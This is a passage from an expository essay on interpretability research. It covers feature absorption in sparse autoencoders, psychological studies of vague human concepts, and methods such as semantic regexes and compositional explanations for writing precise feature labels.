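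The researchers also tested how the set of active units changes as a phrase becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the units active on "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" comes before it, and some units for yellow should also become active. They added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and found a substantial mismatch between how much people think a concept has changed and how much the set of active units changes. Some of this is unavoidable in a Top-K SAE, which limits the number of active units, so each new one displaces another once the limit is reached. But with artificial data built from known properties, wide enough SAEs mostly kept the original units active, so the problem isn't inevitable in every design.

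### Feature absorption

A general unit can also stay inactive on an input that fits its label because a more specific unit already represents the same information. Researchers call this feature absorption. It happens because training rewards an SAE for keeping few units active. If a unit for words like "stasis" already indicates that the word starts with s, activating a separate unit for s would add little information and increase the number of active units. The label "starts with s" then describes the general unit correctly, apart from a list of exceptions unrelated to the letter. The feature for women's names that stops responding to "Lily" is another example.

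In one of the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues studied, the unit for the letter s missed 682 of the test tokens that start with s. Other units had absorbed 486 of them, and one of those units absorbed 306. That unit was active on "stal" and "stasis", but also on "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController", so it seems to respond to the letters "st" anywhere in a token.

Researchers found 7,067 absorbing units in 31 SAEs, and none fell within the unit whose function it had taken over. Absorption is usually described as a relation between a general category and a narrower one inside it, such as words starting with "s" and words starting with "st". Words with "st" anywhere in them don't fit this description, because some start with other letters. About half of the absorbing units' tokens didn't start with the relevant letter. Most of the units responded to a word or stem, often along with its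 translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

This matters for anyone who wants to arrange features in a hierarchy, as people place tennis under sport. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out what such a hierarchy requires and test SAEs trained on visual data. For example, whenever a unit for tennis rackets is active, the unit for tennis should be active too, usually at least as strongly. The more specific unit should respond to a narrower range of pictures, and the units under tennis should resemble one another.

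They find that the units offer a reasonable starting point for hierarchies but that absorption systematically spoils them. In hard absorption, the unit for tennis switches off when the unit for rackets is active. In soft absorption, it stays active but weakens as the racket unit grows stronger. Soft absorption would also make a unit's activation a poor guide to typicality, since the clearest picture of a tennis match might activate "tennis" only weakly because several more specific units were already active.

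Spelling provides a stricter test for language models, because every token that starts with "tw" must start with t. Zhang and colleagues checked 58,104 combinations of an SAE and a pair of nested categories. The units preserved the nesting in only 0.8 per cent of them. In 39 per cent, both categories led to the same unit, and in 29 per cent, neither unit's set of tokens was inside the other's. "Tw", for instance, ended up under the unit for w, because that unit responds to w as the second letter and is active on fewer tokens than the unit for t.

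The same SAEs do contain some sensible hierarchies. For example, units for Reuters and CNN fall under one for news media. Among pairs whose broader unit was active on less than 1 per cent of tokens, 70 per cent passed a test of whether the narrower unit was a kind of the broader one. But 87 per cent of the narrower units fell under a broader unit too general for the pairing to be informative.

### The model, the SAE or the category?

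A unit could fail to match "starts with b" because the model doesn't represent first letters, because the SAE represents them badly, or because "starts with b" is the wrong category to look for.

The model is not mostly at fault in this case. A simple classifier trained on the same activity identified the first letter of 95.8 per cent of test tokens, so the information is present. This doesn't show that the model uses letters as categories, because people gave the classifier the right answers during training. The model does seem to be at fault for some tokens, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". The unit for b tends to miss these verbs, other units rarely absorb them, and the model encodes their first letter weakly.

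The results depend heavily on the SAE's settings, even when the model stays the same. In the largest Top-K SAEs, absorption affected 22 to 32 per cent of the tokens that the classifier got right when 20 to 40 units were active at a time. In every Top-K SAE with at least 160 active units, it affected 2.4 per cent or less. But with 640 active, units became too broad, and one letter's main unit was active on at least half the tokens of about nine letters. A researcher looking at the same layer of the same model could therefore find units with strange exceptions or units that respond to many letters, depending on how many active units she chose to allow.

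The choice of category also matters, though it is harder to say how much. Nobody trained the SAEs to find first letters, and 89 per cent of the roughly 270,000 units that Zhang and colleagues examined matched no letter, prefix, initial capital or leading space. This isn't surprising, since words differ in more than spelling. A fairer test is whether a unit matches any category that someone can state. A language model produced a rule for 79 per cent of a random sample of units, but only 26 per cent of the sample had a rule that passed a held-out test, and that test did not use tokens in their true proportions.

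Some of the remaining units may respond to a coherent category that neither people nor language models have identified. The researchers found a hint of this in pairs of units that were often active together. In one pair, one unit responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs for arranging and sorting. A language model identified nothing in common between the two, but the tokens that activated both were mostly verbs for adding, inserting, removing or deleting. But only seven of 120 such pairs produced a clear category that the language model hadn't predicted, so undiscovered categories probably don't explain most of the mismatch.

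The letters also show that units can be hard to label for reasons unrelated to how human concepts work. The units didn't match "starts with b" even though it has a perfect definition, unlike "game", which has no agreed one.

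## Would human concepts pass the tests set for feature labels?

Most categories are less tidy than "starts with b". People can't define "game" or "furniture", but they use both words every day and nobody thinks they should stop. It can therefore seem unfair to count it against a feature that no one can say exactly when it is active. Set out in steps, the complaint is:

1. A feature has an exact label only if someone can define what activates it.
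2. Most human concepts have no definitions.
3. We trust human concepts anyway.
4. Therefore, lacking an exact label is no defect in a feature.

If most human concepts have no definitions and we are right to trust them anyway, people who demand exact feature labels are applying a double standard. The first claim is well supported, at least if a definition has to be something that speakers can state. The second depends on how well people apply such concepts, which psychologists have measured in several ways.

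### Do people agree about what is furniture?

For *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg gave 30 students 540 pairs of an item and a category and asked them twice, a few weeks apart, whether each item belonged to its category. The candidates for "science" included chemistry, dentistry, history and advertising. The students agreed with one another and gave consistent answers about clear cases, such as whether a chair or a cucumber is furniture. They disagreed, and often changed their answers, about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends.

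The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports that people changed their answers about borderline items up to 22 per cent of the time, on questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" Someone answering at random would change her answer half the time, so people were much more consistent than chance even on borderline items.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the students' answers and found that the chance of a "yes" rises with an item's typicality, with some systematic exceptions. For example, people tend to rate an item that merely looks like a member of the category as more typical than their yes-or-no answers would suggest. Disagreement is therefore fairly predictable and mostly concerns items that resemble the category only in part.

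People can also disagree with experts. In an earlier experiment that Hampton describes, people read about an animal that was born to two zebras but looked and behaved just like a horse after a special diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra. A biologist would mark most of these answers wrong. Hampton suggests that people may have thought the diet could change the animal's nature, or that they weren't using "zebra" as the name of a species. So a person's score depends partly on who decides which answers are right.

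### Different ideas of a finch

People agree less about typicality than about membership. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) reports that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou compared the typicality ratings of every pair of people in 20 groups. The average correlation between two people ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 across groups. When people rated the same items again, up to a month later, their new ratings correlated with their old ones at about 0.80.

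Rosch had reported much higher agreement, but she compared the average ratings of groups of people, and averages become more stable as groups grow. If the correlation between two people is *r*, the correlation between the averages of two groups of *n* people is

*nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.45 and 20 people in each group, this comes to 0.94. So an average rating can be very reliable even though it is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

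Barsalou concluded that stable concepts are an "analytic fiction" and that people assemble a concept afresh each time they need it. Scott disagrees, pointing out that most of the changes in a person's ratings concerned moderately typical items, where a seven-point scale leaves plenty of room to choose different numbers, and that people were more consistent when they ranked items instead. Barsalou also found that American students rated swans and peacocks as highly typical birds when asked to take a Chinese point of view. Scott replies that they may have been rating a different concept, something like "bird from a Chinese point of view". These replies are reasonable, and in any case two people can disagree about how typical a penguin is while agreeing that it is a bird.

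In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many different concepts people attach to the same word. They recruited 1,799 people and asked half of them about animals and half about American politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. When asked the same questions again, people gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time.

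The researchers sorted people into groups with similar answers, allowing for this inconsistency. They found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. After estimating how many groups their sample had missed, they concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was between 14 and 70 per cent for animals, and between 13 and 33 per cent for politicians.

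Marti and colleagues also report that two people agreed on 50 per cent of judgements on average, but this figure is hard to interpret. If a fraction *p* of people choose the whale, two people picked at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below a half. Some words scored as low as 33 per cent, so the measure can't be a simple rate of agreement.

The participants also guessed how many people would agree with each of their answers. They tended to guess about two-thirds, whatever the true figure, and most thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody else had given the same answer.

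These results are better evidence that people associate different information with a word than that they apply it to different things. In a second experiment, nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. People can recognise a seal without deciding whether it is graceful. Tests such as Huang and colleagues' are about what a label applies to, and people do quite well at that outside the borderline cases. The variation would matter more for a label such as "graceful animals", because two readers would expect the feature to be active on different animals.

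### Mistakes about odd numbers

People can know a word's definition and still misapply the word. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), the psychologist Gary Lupyan shows that educated adults often refuse to count scalene triangles (those with three unequal sides) as triangles. Some also call 798 an odd number, perhaps because two of its three digits are odd. People make these mistakes even when they have unlimited time and can state the rule in full.

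This supports the complaint about a double standard, since it shows that people fall short of perfect scores even on words that have definitions. But a definition also gives people a way to correct mistakes. Someone who calls 798 odd has broken a rule she accepts, and a friend can correct her by pointing to the 8. Two people who disagree about whether bookends are furniture may have no such rule to consult.

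### The best score a person could get

We can measure how well people would do on the tests set for labels by scoring one person's answers against another's. For example, two people could each decide whether a word applies to 100 items.

| | Second person says yes | Second person says no |
|---|---|---|
| First person says yes | 32 | 8 |
| First person says no | 8 | 52 |

Two competent users of a word might each apply it to 40 items, with 32 items chosen by both. Precision and recall are then both 32/40, so one person scores an F1 of 0.8 when the other's choices are treated as the correct answers. This score is a human ceiling. A label with an F1 of 0.78 on the same items would be nearly as good as a second person, so it would be unreasonable to reject it for scoring below 1.

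We can also use the ceiling to work out how much disagreement borderline cases can explain. Suppose people always agree about clear cases, and each person independently says yes to borderline cases half the time. With *c* clear members and *b* borderline items, each person applies the word to *c* + *b*/2 items on average, and two people both apply it to *c* + *b*/4. The 40 and 32 in the example then require 24 clear members and 32 borderline items, so nearly a third of the collection has to be borderline to bring the ceiling down to 0.8.

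An F1 of 0.56, the average for GPT-4's labels, would require far more borderline items. If two people each still applied the word to 40 items, they could agree on only about 22. About 70 of the 100 items would then have to be borderline, and only about 5 could be clear members. Few ordinary collections of words or sentences have so many borderline items.

To measure a ceiling, researchers need to keep each person's answers. If 60 per cent of people call bookends furniture, no yes-or-no answer can agree with more than 60 per cent of them. If a dataset stores only the majority's answer, it lists bookends as furniture and researchers can't see this limit. If it keeps every answer, researchers can leave out one person, score that person's answers against the others', and repeat this for everyone. The average is a typical person's score, and researchers can score a label against the same people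 in the same way. They can also give less weight to a label's mistakes on items that divided people.

A low ceiling can come from careless mistakes as well as from a vague concept. Oikarinen and colleagues put the rate of such mistakes at about 13 per cent, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If someone made mistakes at this rate on 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show lizards, she would find 87 of the lizards but also pick 1,287 other pictures. Her precision would be about 0.06 and her F1 about 0.12.

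Nobody would conclude from this that she doesn't know what a lizard is. Real people probably make fewer mistakes on pictures that look nothing like a lizard, but paid raters who work through pictures quickly will make some. If researchers treated these careless mistakes as the limit of human accuracy, they could excuse almost any label.

### Are the labels' mistakes borderline cases?

Huang and colleagues don't give a human ceiling for their test, but it was probably close to 1, because they had removed the ambiguous sentences. Removing them made the test easier for the labels, because nobody had to decide whether "pizza and related food items" covers lasagne.

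Most of the remaining mistakes are clear-cut. People may disagree about bookends, but not about whether Thursday is a day of the week. Huang and colleagues list one mistake of each kind for eight labels.

| Label, in brief | Fits the label, but the neuron was inactive | Does not fit, but the neuron was active |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | Thursday | Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
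| Four-digit years | 2003 | Revamping a website |
| The word "most" and comparisons | "the most talented artist" | Hostility between people |
| Colour words | Magenta | Opening a bakery |
| Reflexive pronouns | "herself" | Twisting a doorknob |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | Stephen Hawking | A software engineer |
| Technology, especially Linux and robots | Ubuntu, a version of Linux | A restraining order |
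| Verbs of movement or running out | "evade" | Loving ice cream |

"Evade" is the closest to a borderline case here, since someone can evade a question without moving. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the table doesn't show how common such mistakes are. But their further analysis suggests that vagueness explains only a small part of the error.

Some of the labels described the form of words, such as their spelling, which leaves little room for borderline cases. These labels had an average precision of 0.78, meaning that they failed on 22 per cent of the inputs that fitted them. The rest had an average precision of 0.62 and failed on 38 per cent. Even if vagueness explained the whole 16-point difference, it would account for less than half of the other labels' failures. The true share is probably lower, because neurons that respond to spelling may be easier to describe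 for other reasons.

Vagueness is an even weaker explanation for why neurons were active on inputs that didn't fit their labels. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels with this problem and found that in most cases the extra inputs were unrelated to the label but had something in common with one another. In at least six cases, the neuron responded to the opposite of what its label described. One labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was about as active on "drastic", "major" and "enormous" as on "negligible" and "minor". The first three words clearly don't fit the label, although a label about the size of a change might have covered all five.

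Another neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and was often inactive on names of days that didn't follow "on". A label for days and internet platforms after the word "on" would have been more accurate and still short. In this case the labeller missed a pattern that people can describe.

When a person calls 798 odd, we can say that she means odd but has made a mistake, because we have other evidence of what she means, such as her ability to state the rule. There was no such evidence for saying that the neuron represents days of the week but sometimes makes mistakes, and the pattern with "on" explains its behaviour without supposing any mistakes. Even if that defence of the original label were right, the label would still mislead anyone who used it to predict when the neuron is active.

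Vagueness may still matter for some labels. For a feature labelled "sarcastic remarks", people might disagree about so many examples that even an excellent label would get a modest score. But using vagueness to excuse a label's score requires evidence about that particular label, and vagueness doesn't excuse the scores of GPT-4's labels in general.

### Why we trust vague words

People can also ask one another what a vague word covers, which a reader of feature labels mostly can't do. Two friends carrying the furniture indoors before it rains can decide whether the plant pots count without agreeing on what furniture is, or even having the same concept of it. *Avoiding Conflict* argues more generally that speakers can coordinate without conceptual agreement, and treats differences in what people know about words as a normal result of differences in expertise.

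People don't always ask what others mean when they should. Marti and colleagues' participants overestimated how many others shared their views, and someone who expects agreement has little reason to check. But misunderstandings often come to light later, when people act on them. Children learn words from people who correct them, and adults go on correcting one another. A timber merchant who sells beech as elm may have to refund the customer, so he has a reason to learn to tell them apart. A wrong label in a directory of features has no consequences for the model that wrote it, and the error can remain for years unless someone tests the label.

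When a lot depends on a word, people often stop relying on a rough shared understanding and decide what it covers. Marti and colleagues mention the US Supreme Court's 1893 decision that tomatoes counted as vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit. The court only had to settle a case about what somebody owed, not define "vegetable" for every occasion. So we trust ordinary concepts only up to a point, and we are treating feature labels as we treat our own words when we ask for more precision in a label that an auditor will rely on.

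Researchers can run any sentence through a model to see whether a unit is active, and they will get the same answer next month. Psychologists can't do this with a person's concept of furniture. Mistakes in a feature's label are therefore easier to find, and there is less excuse for leaving them uncorrected.

### The reader of a label

The complaint about a double standard also depends on a mistaken comparison between a person's concept of a game, which she uses herself, and a label, which describes a feature to someone who doesn't have it. The unit works the same way in the model whatever anyone calls it.

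A woman who has picked mushrooms since childhood may recognise the safe ones by sight without being able to define them, and her family can reasonably trust her judgement. But if she leaves a guest a note that reads "the brown ones under the oak are fine", the guest has only the note, and it may lead him to poisonous mushrooms even though her judgement is excellent. Whether the note is good enough is therefore a separate question from whether she can recognise safe mushrooms.

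A feature is more like her skill, and a label is more like her note. So the complaint is right that a feature without an exact label isn't necessarily defective. But this doesn't help someone who has to rely on the label. Labels should meet the standards we set for instructions and descriptions written for other people, and we expect those to be right about clear cases.

The comparison also shows why an exact label doesn't require a definition. If the guest knows what a chanterelle is, the woman can write "chanterelles" without defining the word. In the same way, "games" would be a very good label for a feature that was active on all the things people call games and on nothing else. It would pass Huang and colleagues' test, because the test doesn't require a label to state necessary and sufficient conditions.

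The label "games" still wouldn't be exact, as a defender of the complaint could point out. A unit is either active or inactive on a description of ring-a-ring-a-roses, but it may be unclear whether ring-a-ring-a-roses is a game. A label in ordinary words therefore usually can't match a unit perfectly. But the mismatch would be limited to cases where people themselves are unsure or disagree. The label would still be right about chess and tax returns, whereas GPT-4's label was wrong about Thursday and Philadelphia.

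So the argument fails at its first step, because a label can be accurate about every clear case without anyone defining what activates the feature. We do trust human concepts without definitions, as the argument claims, but partly because people mostly agree about clear cases and can resolve the others. The argument still gives a reason not to demand more agreement from a label than people reach among themselves. Before blaming the label "sarcastic remarks" for a low score, a researcher should find out how well people agree about sarcasm.

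## Can a restricted language make feature labels precise?

A good label in ordinary words can leave readers unsure whether it applies to some inputs, because the words are vague or ambiguous. Huang and colleagues suggested writing labels in a language with exact rules, and *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a small language designed for this purpose. The name comes from regular expressions, or regexes, which programmers use to search for patterns in text. For example, "colou?r" finds both "color" and "colour", because the question mark makes the "u" optional.

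### How semantic regexes work

The basic parts of a semantic regex are symbols, lexemes and fields. A labeller can limit a part to a context, put parts in sequence, allow alternatives or make a part optional.

| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
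| Field | `[:field color:]` | Words related in meaning, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
| Sequence | `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` | A politician's title followed by a surname |
| Alternatives | `[:symbol and:]` and `[:symbol or:]` with a vertical bar between them | Either "and" or "or" |
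| Optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | Both "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

Boggust and colleagues built this list by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding a component when they repeatedly found a pattern that the notation didn't cover. They stopped when the notation could describe every feature they had examined.

One ordinary-language label in their study begins "The presence of the sequence 54" and then mentions years, times and numbers associated with events. The semantic regex for the same feature is `[:symbol 54:]`. A reader can't tell from the longer label whether the feature should activate on the 54 in a street address, but the regex implies that it should. If that turned out to be wrong, the labeller would have to add a context to the regex. Similarly, the labeller would have to rewrite GPT-4's label "sentence-ending punctuation,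 specifically periods" as either `[:symbol .:]` or `[:field sentence-ending punctuation:]`, and only the second would include question marks.

### Are semantic regexes more accurate?

Boggust and colleagues tested the notation on 100 features per layer from three sets of SAEs, one for GPT-2 and two for Gemma 2. They compared it with two ways of writing labels in ordinary English, one based on Paulo and colleagues' method and the other on OpenAI's. GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged all the labels. In the detection test, it decided which passages fitted a label, and chance would give a score of 0.5. For the clarity score, it wrote text to fit the label, and the researchers measured how reliably this text activated the feature more than random text did. Chance would give a clarity score of 0.

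| | Semantic regexes | Paulo and colleagues' method | OpenAI's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 139 | 55 |
| Detection, GPT-2 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Detection, Gemma 2, smaller SAEs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Detection, Gemma 2, larger SAEs | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Clarity, GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Clarity, Gemma 2, smaller SAEs | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Clarity, Gemma 2, larger SAEs | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

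Boggust and colleagues describe the semantic regexes as on a par with ordinary language. This is fair for clarity but generous for detection, where the regexes did worse than the longer English labels in all three sets. They also did worse than both English methods when measured by how well GPT-4o-mini's ratings separated activating passages from random ones. GPT-4o-mini was given a short description of the notation and a few examples, so it may have misread some regexes. But the gap remained when the researchers used the stronger GPT-4o on a sample of GPT-2 features.

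The regexes were more consistent. The researchers took five features from each layer of GPT-2 and had each method label every feature five times, using different samples of activating passages. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for OpenAI's method and never for Paulo and colleagues' method. Some of this difference is due to length, because there are many more ways to word a label of 139 characters than one of 41. Consistency helps a researcher notice that two features have the same function. For example, two Gemma features got the regex `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, while their English labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers". But with a small vocabulary, features that differ could also get the same label, as happened with the 101 features that experts labelled "plural nouns".

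Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people understand the notation. They recruited 24 AI experts from their own organisation and chose 12 GPT-2 features that had both an accurate semantic regex and an accurate English label. Each expert saw regexes for three features and English labels for three others. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. Their score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. On 9 of the 12 features, experts who saw the regex scored at least as high on average as those who saw the English label.

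The mistakes are more informative than the averages, since only about six people saw each label. One feature responded to forms of "expected to". Its English label added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction, so one expert wrote a near miss about someone who didn't know what "expected to" means, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. Nobody who saw `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` made this mistake. English worked better for a feature that responded to days of the week in full sentences. Experts who saw `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly.

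The study therefore suggests that people can use the notation with little training, contrary to what Huang and colleagues feared about formal languages. It doesn't show how often a semantic regex is right, because the researchers chose features with accurate labels.

### What counts as a colour word?

A simple program can check whether a passage contains the string "54", but not whether it matches `[:field color:]`, because that requires deciding which words are colour words. "Red" is one and "Thursday" isn't, while "pale", "rusty" and "transparent" are less clear. In Boggust and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini made every such decision, so a regex's score depended partly on which words it classified as colour words.

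Lexemes have borderline cases too, since "colorful" may or may not count as a form of "color". Even symbols are ambiguous, because the notation doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` matches "Fruit". A few extra rules could settle cases like these, but fields would still be vague because they can contain any phrase. One of the worked examples given to GPT-4o-mini was `[:field human rights legislation:]`, which is an ordinary English label in brackets.

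Readers may not even be able to tell what kind of relation a field stands for. Boggust and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift. A reader of its regex, `[:field musician:]`, could reasonably expect the feature to also respond to "guitarist".

The notation does specify how the parts combine. `[:field color:][:symbol and:][:field color:]` requires a colour word, then "and", then another colour word, so a reader can't mistake it for a label about colours in general. But combining vague parts doesn't make them less vague. If two readers agree 90 per cent of the time about each of two parts, and their disagreements are independent, they agree about both parts only 81 per cent of the time.

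Verbal definitions have the same limitation. Defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" leaves it as vague as "man". Someone who then defines "man" must either leave some words in that definition undefined or keep defining words forever. On Fodor's view, hardly any word can be defined in the first place.

For some fields, the process does end. A labeller can replace `[:field days of the week:]` with seven symbols and lose almost nothing except abbreviations. She could also list colour words, though the list would be long and she would have to decide whether "rusty" counts. Nobody could list every phrase about human rights legislation. Unfortunately, fields are most common where the features are most complicated. Boggust and colleagues labelled 1,000 features from each layer and found that later layers needed longer regexes with more fields.

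### Formulas with exact parts

An earlier method avoided vague parts by building labels from concepts that people had already marked in pictures. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied a network that recognises scenes in photographs. They used pictures with regions marked for 1,105 concepts, including water, river and the colour blue. For each neuron, a program searched for the combination of concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matched the regions where the neuron was most active. One neuron got the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

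The combinations often improved on single words. One neuron was labelled "bullring" when only one concept was allowed, but a formula of ten concepts showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. The formulas still fitted poorly. The average intersection over union, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. A score of 0.099 is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.18.

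The search was part of the problem, because the program considered only some of the possible formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) later found that 10 to 40 per cent of such formulas were not the best available when the concepts overlapped. According to *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023), the formulas were also incomplete because they described only a neuron's highest activations.

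However, a better search can't help when the language lacks the right word. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas could see that it responded to vertical rails, but nobody had marked vertical rails in the pictures. A label in ordinary English would have been shorter and more informative.

These formulas give a definite answer for every point in every picture, but only because people had already decided where the water was. To apply "water" to a new picture of a muddy field, someone would have to decide again.

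Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for rules whose parts are exact and don't depend on anyone's judgement. They study the attention layers of GPT-2, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the first of these layers, each part of a rule can be a token. One feature is active on "then" if "If" came earlier in the text. Another responds to the ends of web addresses, but less strongly if the text also contains "twitter". A third tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. A labeller who looks only at activating passages could easily miss the "twitter" rule, since it describes when the feature is less active.

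Friedman and colleagues could describe most of the features fairly well with about 100 "If … then" rules each. They tested the rules on equal numbers of strongly activating and inactive passages, so the rules would probably do worse on ordinary text. The rules also fitted less well in later layers. Rules in those layers refer to other features instead of tokens, so a reader needs labels for those features before she can understand the rules. In the first layer, the parts of each rule are exact, but a list of 100 rules is too long to serve as a label.

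### Splitting a label into separate conditions

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary English but splits a label into conditions that a researcher can test one at a time. GPT-4o first writes several broad explanations of a neuron, then breaks them into sentences that each state a single condition and begin with words such as "This neuron activates when". The method groups sentences with similar meanings, keeps one from each group, and has GPT-4o rewrite each kept sentence up to five times to better predict the neuron's activations.

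The rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in each of the 12 layers tested. In one layer of Llama 3.1, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508. The main comparison was between the method with and without the rewriting, so these figures don't show whether splitting the label helped.

Liu and colleagues show every step of their method for one Llama neuron. GPT-4o's three original explanations were about calculation, the beginnings of lines of code, and incomplete or faulty code. The method split these into 16 conditions and ended up with six. One of the six is that the neuron responds to the "#" that begins a comment in Python code, which is easy to test. Another is that it responds to code with "syntactic or logical flaws", but programmers could disagree about what counts as a logical flaw.

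A third condition is about oddly placed or empty double braces, which are probably the marks the researchers put around activating words before showing the passages to GPT-4o. None of the six conditions mentions calculation, although the first explanation was only about calculation. Splitting a label makes mistakes like these easier to find, because a researcher can test the condition about braces separately. But the words in each condition are still as vague as they would be in a longer label.

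### Carnap's explication

Scientists often make a vague word exact by changing what it covers. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication, the replacement of a loose concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains, he judged a replacement by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters.
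- **Exactness:** the rules for using the new concept are clearer.
- **Fruitfulness:** the new concept helps scientists to state general laws.
- **Simplicity:** if several candidates meet the other criteria, the simplest is best.

Carnap's standard example is "fish". The everyday concept suits fishmongers, but biologists needed another. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) simplifies the biologists' concept to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales, though people once counted them as fish. Carnap accepted this because similarity to the old concept is only one criterion, and biologists can say more about animals if they classify whales separately. He also held that no replacement is uniquely correct, since the old concept was too inexact to determine one.

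The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example. Astronomers kept finding objects similar to the known planets and had no binding definition for deciding which ones counted as planets. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round because of its own gravity, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto and kept the other eight planets.

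The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject without solving philosophical problems about the original one. Carnap replied that many of those problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so stating them more exactly may make them disappear.

### Why researchers can't choose what a feature responds to

A labeller could use explication to make her own words more exact. She could stipulate that `[:field color:]` covers exactly 11 words, from "black" to "yellow", which would make it clear that "rusty" is excluded. But if the feature is active on 40 words, including those 11 and "turquoise", the stipulated label has a precision of 1 and a recall of only 11/40, for an F1 of about 0.43. The vaguer label might well have been more accurate, because most readers would have expected the feature to be active on "turquoise".

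The philosopher Arne Naess proposed a definition of precision that Carnap liked. Roughly, one expression is more precise than another if it allows only some of the other's interpretations and no new ones. By this standard, a label can become more precise without becoming more accurate, because its precision depends on how people can read it, not on what the feature does.

When astronomers excluded Pluto from the planets, they were deciding how to use the word, not making a mistake about planets. But if a feature is active on the names of Pluto and the eight planets, a researcher who labels it "planets" in the new sense is wrong about Pluto, whatever astronomers decide. She may still prefer a simple label that ignores a few exceptions, but those exceptions are errors in her label, unlike the whales that biologists exclude from their concept of fish.

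Strawson's objection is therefore more serious for labels than for scientific terms. Carnap could reply that the original philosophical problem was confused, but a researcher who sharpens a label until it no longer fits the feature cannot, because there was no confusion about which inputs activated the feature.

Researchers can still decide how strong an activation has to be before it counts, as Mu and Andreas did when they considered only the top half per cent, and they can also invent words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words both for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. In one demonstration, they used a new word to control the length of a language model's answers. Researchers who teach a model a new word can decide what it should mean and train the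 model to use it accordingly. But if they coin a word for a concept the model already has, they still have to find out what that concept covers.

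## What should a feature label be required to do?

Researchers can choose how closely a label has to match what a feature responds to. If they insist on a perfect match, almost every label in ordinary words fails. There are several other standards, and a label can do well by one and badly by another.

### Predicting how strongly a feature is active

One option is to judge a label by how well a reader can use it to predict how strongly a feature activates, and not only whether it activates. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of a label in roughly this way, as an approximation, in terms people can understand, of the function from inputs to the unit's activation. Correlation is a suitable test if researchers choose the inputs fairly.

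This can favour a different label than an on-or-off test would. Take the unit that receives five properties of a message and is active when at least three are present, and suppose all 32 combinations are equally common. A reader with the label "at least three of the five" always knows whether the unit is active. But if she predicts 1 for active and 0 for inactive, her predictions have a correlation of only 0.74 with the activations, because she can't tell an activation of 0.5 from one of 2.5. A second reader has the label "the more of these five properties, the stronger the activation" and predicts the number of properties. Her predictions have a correlation of 0.88, even though her label doesn't tell her where the unit switches on.

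Vague labels can therefore do well by this standard, which is an advantage when a feature's activation rises gradually. The standard's main weakness is that a label can predict activations by describing something that tends to accompany the real cause. If nearly all the dated messages in a collection are letters, the label "letters" will predict a feature for dates quite well there but fail on a diary. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this problem with their own score, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

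### Agreeing as well as people agree

Researchers could instead accept a label once it agrees with the feature about as well as two people agree on when the label applies. This allows for borderline cases.

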